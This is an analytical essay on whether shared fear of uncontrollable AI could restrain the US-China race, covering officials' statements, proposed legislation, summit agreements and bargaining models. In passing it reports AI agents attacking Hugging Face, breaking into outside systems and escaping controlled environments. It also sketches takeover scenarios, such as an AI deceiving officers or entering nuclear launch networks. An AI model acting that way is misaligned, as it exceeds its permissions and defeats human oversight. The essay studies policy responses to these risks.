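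A year later, in a national security memorandum on AI, Biden directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test new models for "system autonomy" as well as for weapons and cyber risks. The memorandum's first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Biden's officials treated loss of control as a risk to test for while staying ahead, and neither document proposed halting AI development jointly with China.

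Trump revoked the order when he returned to office and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

### Trump on the "hoax"

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen, as KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) reported. On 14 September he dismissed as a hoax the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same month he phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told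 the audience that neither robots nor AI would take over, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

A leader who means this rejects the second step in the argument, that superintelligence may escape control, so he has no reason to ask whether its builder would lose too.

Trump's tone was milder in a CBS interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that aired in November, five days after the midterm elections. Douthat reminded him that some heads of AI companies put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk could be managed, as Lautier recounts in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Asked about working with Democrats on AI safety, he said "I don't mind guardrails", but that he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

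Two reports of the interview differ on whether Trump himself said that racing China "makes it worth the risk". Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) attributes the line to him, which would mean that he acknowledged the danger and chose to risk it. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* describes the trade-off as part of the question he was asked. The second account is more likely, because Douthat's next question was whether Trump simply thought the risk was not real. Trump replied that it was "not nearly as real" as people say.

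Douthat's question used the same 10 per cent figure as Katzke and Futerman's example, in which leaders build superintelligence despite the danger, even though they see an 80 per cent chance that China would hold back. Trump sees almost no chance of that, since he told Douthat "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." In Katzke and Futerman's model, a government with no trust in its rival builds superintelligence unless loss of control is certain, however much worse it thinks extinction is than Chinese dominance. To make Trump stop, someone would therefore have to convince him both that the danger was real and that China might hold back too.

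His fear of coming second fits poorly with his own claim that China is a year behind. If it is, a safety rule that delayed American laboratories by six months would still leave them ahead. He also told Douthat that China has no guardrails, but the Los Angeles Times reports that China already has a process for controlling the release of its most advanced models, similar to the loose one Washington came to support over the summer.

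When Douthat asked how the risk could be managed, Trump named the Justice Department. He said officials had heard that the head of a big AI company was "doing something bad with AI" and had told the man to get ready to go to jail. Trump did not say who the man was or what he had done. Threatening to jail the people who run AI companies is a way to control them, but it would restrain an AI only as long as they could still restrain it.

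At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but did not say what those elements were. He also promised to oppose regulation, though news outlets differ on his wording. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" in place of "globalist". "Globalist" would mean he rejected international rules but left room for American ones, whereas "robust" would mean he rejected strict rules of any kind. In both versions he opposed anything that would "control or stifle SI", a term he uses for AI of every kind, not just superintelligence.

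Trump's change from "hoax" to "bad elements" may reflect a change of mind. But it also came after elections in which many voters objected to data centres and his party did badly, so he had reason to sound more careful whatever he thought about losing control of AI. The one fear he expressed consistently during these months was that China would win.

### Bessent's more cautious line

Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks with China on AI safety and national security, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). He made his most careful statement on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced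 models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said the two governments would need to manage new kinds of risk together as AI advanced.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described the understanding on human involvement as one about military decisions, although the phrase about human judgment could, on its own, express a fear of losing control. In New York he also said that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". That is a worry about one government misreading the other, perhaps by mistaking an accident for an attack, which could happen even if AI stayed under human control.

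His earlier remarks make the narrower reading more likely. In May, according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), he told CNBC that the purpose of talking to China was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminals. When CBS asked him on 22 November what Americans should be prepared for in an age of AI, he talked about the security of bank software and compared a recent J.P. Morgan outage, caused by a security update, to the sore arm that follows a vaccination (CBS News' *Transcript* (2026)). The interviewer was asking about bank outages, so his answer is weak evidence of his views on superintelligence, but it fits his usual concern with cyberattack and misuse.

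Bessent has spoken far more vividly about China. In December 2025 he said that America's planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get past it, according to Report's *ABŞ maliyyə naziri* (2025). At the same event Trump said that AI could have only one winner. By June 2026 Bessent was calling a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI, the phrase in the title of Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Someone who held the shared fear would think it still mattered a great deal whether either country could control the AI it built.

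In May he also said that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted the two sides would be having them if China had the same lead. A government that negotiates only while it is ahead can comfortably exchange test methods, since doing so gives up little of its lead. It would find a real halt much harder to accept, because a halt lets the follower catch up or, at best, freezes a lead that the leader expected to grow.

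Some officials seem more worried than Trump or Bessent. The Los Angeles Times reports that advanced models have "spooked" parts of the administration. It also found Trump's team divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. Senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, and even officials who fear AI might side with Trump on that point.

### Congress and its advisers

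In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI, which it described as AI that matches or beats human ability in every cognitive field. Leading AI and cloud companies would receive multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department would give AI suppliers its highest priority for scarce materials. The commission feared that China would acquire AGI first, and its recommendation included nothing on how to keep such a system under control.

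In July 2023, two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warned a Senate subcommittee that people might lose control of advanced AI. Amodei testified at the same hearing. At a House hearing in June 2025 on why American AI must lead, Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked the witnesses whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. She also asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could create an AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her questions come close to expressing a shared fear, but one member's questions do not bind the committee or Congress.

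Republican leaders mostly talk about the race with China. In June 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of AI (Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026)). After Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium and told CNN that hurried regulation would lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American. He wanted companies to lead in making AI safer. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, whose committee oversees technology, has said that AI should have rules but that slowing it is an "impossible endeavor".

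The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is based on the opposite fear. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it on 23 September 2026, a day before Xi's visit to the White House. Sanders asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". His office pointed to recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Casar spoke more broadly of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

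The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, roughly the penalty for unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon.

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban any AI system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Commission's AGI would meet that definition. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead uses "exceeds"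 and "most domains", a higher bar that would leave some AGI legal. That difference could determine whether the bill outlaws the Commission's project or only what might come after it.

The bill's second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill therefore treats superintelligence as a threat to the country that builds it. The definition would also cover an obedient system that helped its owners stage a coup, because it does not require the AI to be acting for itself.

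The pause would begin whether or not China agreed to one. In the models, a government does this only if it fears losing control so much that it would hold back even against a racing rival, or if it expects the rival to hold back too. The sponsors would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. Sanders has separately urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause. Opponents can object that American companies would have to stop on the day the law took effect, while talks with China might take years.

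Current employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, have endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Democrats then did well in the November midterms, but unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress takes office, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. They would also have to win over colleagues such as Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, a Democrat who warns of catastrophic damage from unguarded AI but stresses its benefits and has asked for a hearing. Congress has shown more support for supervising AI than for stopping it. In early September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills already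 before the House, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

### The heads of the laboratories

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI models improve, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors and because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He wrote that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. He also warned of cyberattacks and bioterrorism carried out by people using AI.

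A swarm that seized the internet would be out of control in the narrow sense that nobody could easily shut it down. But a country could survive losing hundreds of billions of dollars, so Amodei's example supports the second link much better than the third, which requires the builder to be defeated. He also expected this to happen within a year, so his warning could soon be checked, unlike a warning about superintelligence.

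Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei the same weekend. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that capabilities should not get ahead of alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its builders intend. He asked the government to help with international coordination. Altman also told *Fortune* that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's initial public offering until at least 2027. Elon Musk said he shared Amodei's concerns.

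David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told AI companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they also wanted protection from lawsuits, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could owe enormous sums.

Sacks was right that a company can slow down alone, and doing so would be stronger evidence of fear than publishing an essay. But a laboratory that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful competitor, which is why Altman asked for coordination. Sacks also wrote, "I don't see what you see in the lab." If a senior adviser to the president cannot see the evidence, the White House has to judge the danger partly by trusting companies whose motives it doubts. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside laboratories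 would help, and he said Anthropic would adopt it without waiting for others.

### Is this the saviour premium?

Amodei has argued for an American lead at least as consistently as he has warned about AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI by developing it quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that gave up competing with it. In his September essay, he called for both a slower pace and tighter export controls on China. Four days after it appeared, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said the United States had to stay in front because "you cannot do safety from second place."

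Heck's sentence is close to a definition of the saviour premium, because he gives the danger as a reason for the more careful side to finish first. A Chinese executive could say the same about Beijing, but the United States and China could not both finish first.

However, Amodei also relies on two other reasons for wanting a lead. One is fear of what the Chinese government would do with an AI that obeyed it. *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the benefits AI could bring, but its case for a democratic lead comes from worry about powerful AI in the hands of autocracies. That fear would remain even if both countries' engineers were equally careful.

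The other reason is that a lead gives the leader time. A country a year ahead can spend six months on safety without being overtaken, just as the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down until its competitor draws close. Tan also expects the leader to put safety first when it knows its rival cannot deploy for a long time. Export controls are a way to get that assurance without trusting China or needing its cooperation.

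The saviour premium alone does not seem to explain Amodei's position. In Tan's model, a side that feels the premium and has little trust in its rival races harder as its fear grows. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei became more frightened and asked everyone to slow down. Heck's remark fits the premium better, but it is compatible with Amodei's request if Anthropic wants to go slower only while America stays ahead.

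The United States would begin by cutting off China's chips whether it wanted a safe pause or permanent dominance, so Beijing has little reason to care which motive is stronger. Chip restrictions meant to make an American slowdown safe therefore make it harder for China to believe that the slowdown is sincere, and give Chinese laboratories a reason to hurry.

### Tegmark's objection

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against the case for an American lead in AI. He says that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that nobody is likely to find out before the race is over. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, he argues, both sides would lose if either finished. He concludes that racing serves no national interest, because the winning government would lose power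 to the machine it had built.

He says countries could still race to build what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems designed for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis or driving. The American and Chinese governments would each set safety standards for AI, as they do for drugs or aircraft, to protect themselves from their own companies. Systems that nobody could show to be controllable would fail these standards. The two governments could then press the rest of the world to adopt similar standards.

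If Tegmark is right about control, his plan needs much less trust than a treaty does. Leaders who are certain that nobody could control a superintelligence need only the first three links. Leaders who are less certain, and who think extinction and foreign domination equally bad, would hold back only if they thought the rival was likely enough to do the same. That likelihood would have to be 5 per cent if they put the chance of losing control at 95 per cent, and 90 per cent if they put it at 10 per cent, as in Katzke and Futerman's example.

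Tegmark and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how likely it is that engineers can keep control, and neither has a way to measure that likelihood. The accidents of 2026 show that today's models can get around the limits set for them, though some of the tests behind such reports ran with safeguards switched off. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group that advised Sanders on his bill, thinks the accidents are enough evidence to settle the question. He told the Los Angeles Times that people cannot control AI as it exists now and that it is becoming more powerful. His argument assumes that control will not improve as fast as capability. That is probably true if companies keep their present pace, but Amodei wants them to slow down so that control can keep up.

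Tan would instead object that America does not escape the danger by staying out of the race if China is certain to build superintelligence anyway. Tegmark's answer depends on Beijing recognizing that its own companies could overthrow it. Chinese technical experts have come close to writing this, but Xi has not said it in public.

Leahy agrees with Tegmark about the national interest but would not rely on each government to restrain itself. He wants Washington to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security and negotiate an agreement in which each side monitors the other. Such an agreement would supply the fifth link, which Tegmark's plan does not need as long as both governments are frightened enough.

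### How far the American record supports the claim

Washington and Beijing have nearly the same suspicions about each other's intentions. *Global Times* called Amodei's warning a plan to keep China down. Trump says that China is the only one happy about American opposition to AI, and has accused it of stirring up the protests against data centres. He describes Xi as "all-in" on the technology. By contrast, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's government was privately worried about the growing risks, but the official spoke anonymously and Trump has not repeated that view.

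| Link | White House | Congress and its advisers | Heads of laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Unclear. Trump uses the word for AI in general. | The Commission wants to build AGI and the bill would ban superintelligence, so both take such systems seriously. | Strong support. |
| It may escape control | Trump denies it. Some officials are reportedly worried. | Sanders says so. Republican leaders talk mainly about China. | Strong support from Amodei and Altman. |
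| Its builder would lose too | None. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. | The bill's definition includes overthrowing the American government. | Weak. Amodei's main example is enormous damage, short of defeat. |
| The other side thinks so | One anonymous official sees private concern in Beijing. Trump sees a rival with no guardrails. | Little. Sanders wants talks with Xi but does not show that Xi shares his fear. | Little. Altman wants coordination, while Heck doubts that safety is possible from second place. |
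| Each can tell whether the other is holding back | Senior officials doubt it. | The bill calls for agreements, but its summary gives no method of checking them. | Amodei's evaluators would watch laboratories that let them in, which so far means American ones. |

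## What the two governments have agreed and how they read each other

Washington and Beijing distrust each other's warnings about AI, but they have signed or announced common positions on it at least five times since 2023. None of these is a treaty, provides for inspections, or limits what a laboratory may build. They are still relevant to whether shared fear restrains the race, because each government can learn something about the other's fears from what it endorses and how its delegates behave in meetings.

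### Bletchley, Woodside and Geneva

The first text both governments endorsed is also the most explicit about losing control of AI. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable AI models. They said the danger could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning misaligned AI. But they promised only research and further meetings, and did not discuss whether an uncontrolled system would defeat the country that built it. Beijing sent a vice-minister of science and technology, so China's endorsement is weak evidence of what Xi thought. At a later summit in the same series, held in Paris in February 2025, China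 signed the closing statement and the United States refused.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced systems. Xinhua announced the talks without mentioning any danger, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2023), and Chinese commentators wanted Washington to stop holding back Chinese technology companies. Xi may have been more worried in private. The Los Angeles Times later reported that he and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the two capitals, a "red phone" for AI.

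The talks took place at a Geneva hotel in May 2024, with about nine officials on each side. According to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024), the mood was cordial, but the two sides reached no concrete agreement and set no date for another meeting. Both stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American AI Safety Institute, led a long presentation on measuring and monitoring AI systems. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI in ways that threatened human rights, and the Chinese complained about export controls and limits on investment. On the same day, the United States announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, including a quadrupled rate for electric cars.

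Yang Tao, the diplomat who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, represented China in the talks with Kelly. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Bloomberg that China seemed to treat the talks as part of managing its relationship with the United States, while the Americans treated them as part of managing AI. After the talks, the ministry's spokesman, Wang Wenbin, said China was willing to work with the United States on using AI for sustainable development and to keep talking about risk.

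### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. It was a political statement with no legal force and no means of checking compliance.

The Lima wording is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the computers that assess it and the networks that carry orders. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could still report incoming missiles to a president and recommend a response, leaving him a few minutes to agree.

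There is a case for reading more into the commitment. Biden and Xi made it themselves, and they accepted a common rule about machines and catastrophe. China was also reluctant to cooperate on anything nuclear. It had suspended arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Such a country might even have a use for automation. If it feared that a first strike could kill its leaders, a machine that retaliated without orders would make its threats more credible, which was the purpose of the Soviet "dead hand". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the statement was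 "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI".

However, neither side was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. The United States had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Accepting the rule also took almost no trust, because a leader who wants to stay in charge of his own weapons has good reason to keep the launch decision for himself whatever his rival does. Holding back from superintelligence would take much more trust. The Lima statement therefore shows that the two governments can agree on a restraint when they give up little by accepting it, but not that they would accept one that could make them lose the race.

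The rule also deals with leaders handing the launch decision to software, which is a different kind of failure from losing control of an AI. A system that had escaped its builder would not need to be given the decision. It might break into the launch network or deceive the officers who advise the president, in which case a human would still have made the decision.

The statement is almost no help in working out what Biden or Xi believed about superintelligence, because leaders with very different beliefs could have signed it. A leader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have signed to guard against faulty software. A leader who expected to build a superintelligence and control it could also have signed, as could one who was terrified of it.

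### The Beijing and Washington summits

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he found its view "far more laissez-faire". He told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's view changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model able to break into government, banking and hospital systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, American officials said alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. Much of the alarm was about a powerful cyberweapon rather than losing control of AI.

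The Beijing summit produced no public commitment on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the leaders discussed technology only lightly and that neither government explicitly mentioned the subject in its account of the meeting. A commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue and calling the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

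After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced further agreements to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters he prefers the name "super intelligence" because "artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," a reason unrelated to machines outperforming people.

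Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. Washington can therefore point to an agreement with "super intelligence" in its title, but neither side has acknowledged in it that a machine far more capable than people might be possible.

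Each side also told its public that the other agreed with it. Hours before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". A reader in Washington would conclude that Xi wanted nothing to change. In the Chinese summary, which Stan quotes, Trump told Xi that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it, so a reader in Beijing would conclude that Trump was worried. The quoted words closely resemble a sentence in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Trump may have said them out of courtesy, or a Chinese official may have reworded what he said.

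Two days later Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. According to the Chinese summary, Xi said almost the opposite, that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and not guard against each other, which is an easy position for the country that is behind.

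The new dialogue came closest to addressing loss of control in Bessent's list of possible topics. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he suggests that the two governments discuss how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. That puts runaway AI on the American agenda, but as an emergency to manage after it has begun. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Days earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

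### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for better coordination on AI's safety risks and repeats only his general call for human control.

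Bessent's wording varied within the interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and then that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. A drone could not choose a target alone under the first version, but it could under the second if an officer had approved the operation. The second version would require little of either army. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure may simply follow the machine's recommendations. The United States was moving in the same direction. On 30 September its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times.

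If Bessent described the conversation correctly, the principle behind the Lima statement had been extended from nuclear weapons to other major uses of force, under a president who had shown little interest in Biden's dialogue. That gives some support to Sullivan's view that Lima made further agreement possible. But the principle still concerned what commanders may delegate to AI. When CNBC asked how it fitted with the race, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the rule on military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

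Trump described the outcome more broadly, as "joint guardrails". He told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported. A few days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

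Later on the 19th, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

The governments had promised another exchange on AI in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th and were still settling the agenda and delegations. It is not yet clear whether the meeting took place or what came of it. The dialogue was meant for officials who could compare testing methods and work out how alerts would function, so the conversation between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen does not replace it.

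Even the number of earlier meetings is uncertain. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. But the American administration described the November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred him to the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

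Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who run the trade talks, chaired the September session, and United Daily News reported that preparations for November also went through the trade channel. Both men meet often and can speak for their presidents, which the officials in Geneva could not easily do. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so either side may suspect that an alarming statement about AI is a negotiating tactic.

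### How each side reads the other

Americans who attended the Geneva talks came away thinking their Chinese counterparts did not share their fear of uncontrollable AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He said they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so talk of misaligned AI and loss of control seemed abstract to them.

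If Sullivan is right, each government misjudged the other's fear of uncontrollable AI, with the Americans concluding that Beijing was not afraid and Beijing that the Americans were pretending to be.

The testimony should be discounted somewhat because it appeared two years after the talks and all of it comes from Americans. Bloomberg's account, which drew on two Biden officials within days of the meeting, was warmer, though the Chinese could have been polite but unmoved. The Americans had also brought their own grievance, about human rights. Four months after the meeting, China's standards committee published a framework that included the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans. Some Chinese experts were clearly taking the subject seriously by then, whether or not Yang's delegation was.

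Public statements are the closest thing to testimony from the Chinese negotiators. Wang said after Geneva that China was willing to discuss risk, and Guo called the new dialogue an "important pathway" in September 2026. Neither said what Chinese officials thought of the American warnings. The Fudan commentary is friendlier than anything the American delegates recall, but it comes from academics interpreting a summit. Sullivan may therefore have described Beijing's suspicion accurately, and the Chinese delegates may still have gone home more worried than they let the Americans see.

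A government might also expect its rival to hold back for reasons other than fear. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several AI races and are concentrating on using AI in factories and robots. If Washington believed this, it could expect China to hold back on superintelligence even if the two governments didn't share a fear of uncontrollable AI.

Many in Washington do not believe that China is more interested in applying AI than in building AGI. Sheehan said people there are so sure AGI will transform the world that they cannot imagine China ignoring it, and they wonder whether its interest in applications is a "fake out" for a secret programme in the mountains. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks instead that China is behind. He notes that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain of too little computing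 power, and that some have said they may never catch up. If China is holding back only because it lacks chips, it will stop holding back when it gets them. An American official who agrees with Remler would therefore rely on export controls, rather than shared fear, to restrain China.

Beijing has less need to guess about American intentions, because the big American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI and Trump talks about winning. Chinese officials could accept that some Americans are truly afraid and still expect the United States to race.

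Past agreements have added to the distrust. Officials in Washington now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's negotiations on cybersecurity left American companies worse off. Remler expects Beijing to use its familiar method of winning concessions by stressing how far behind it is. This history helps explain why senior American officials doubt that anyone could enforce an AI agreement. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said this was because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

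Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Obama, heard a different objection from Chinese officers when she proposed hotlines and rules for encounters at sea. In an interview that ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* quotes, she says they gave two answers. If the Americans wanted such measures so much, they should pay for them by giving way on something like Taiwan. And measures that reduced the risk of an accident would encourage the Americans to behave more dangerously. (The two countries did agree on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, after she had left office.)

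The second answer is also a serious argument about AI, because a government that expects to contain an accident with a phone call may be more willing to run the experiment that causes one. China agreed to an incident channel in 2026, which suggests either that it now worries more about accidents than about encouraging American risk-taking, or that it thinks the Americans will take the risks anyway.

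### What an incident channel could change

Under the September agreement, either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own AI. The channel was designed for emergencies, but it could also change what each side believes about the other, because admitting an accident is riskier than giving a speech about danger. A government that reports an accident reveals a weakness in its laboratories to its main rival, and it would be less likely to do so if its talk of danger were only a tactic.

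The numbers in this example are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose Beijing sees a 20 per cent chance that Washington truly fears losing control of AI. It also thinks that Washington would hold back half the time if it had this fear, and never if it didn't. Beijing therefore initially sees a 10 per cent chance that Washington will hold back.

| What Beijing observes | Likely if Washington is frightened | Likely if it is not | Chance that Washington is frightened | Chance that it holds back |
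|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 20% | 10% |
| A speech about the danger | 90% | 60% | 27% | 14% |
| A prompt alert about an American accident | 60% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Silence about an accident that Beijing discovers itself | 40% | 90% | 10% | 5% |

In one case derived from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a frightened government would pause only if it saw at least a 20 per cent chance of restraint. Here the alert would take Beijing past that point, but the speech would not. The last row shows the danger of having a channel, since a government that promises to report accidents and then hides one looks worse than it did before.

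An alert could also backfire even if it works as intended. Beijing might conclude from an American accident that American engineers are careless and its own would do better, which is the belief behind the saviour premium. That belief would be harder to hold if both governments sent alerts.

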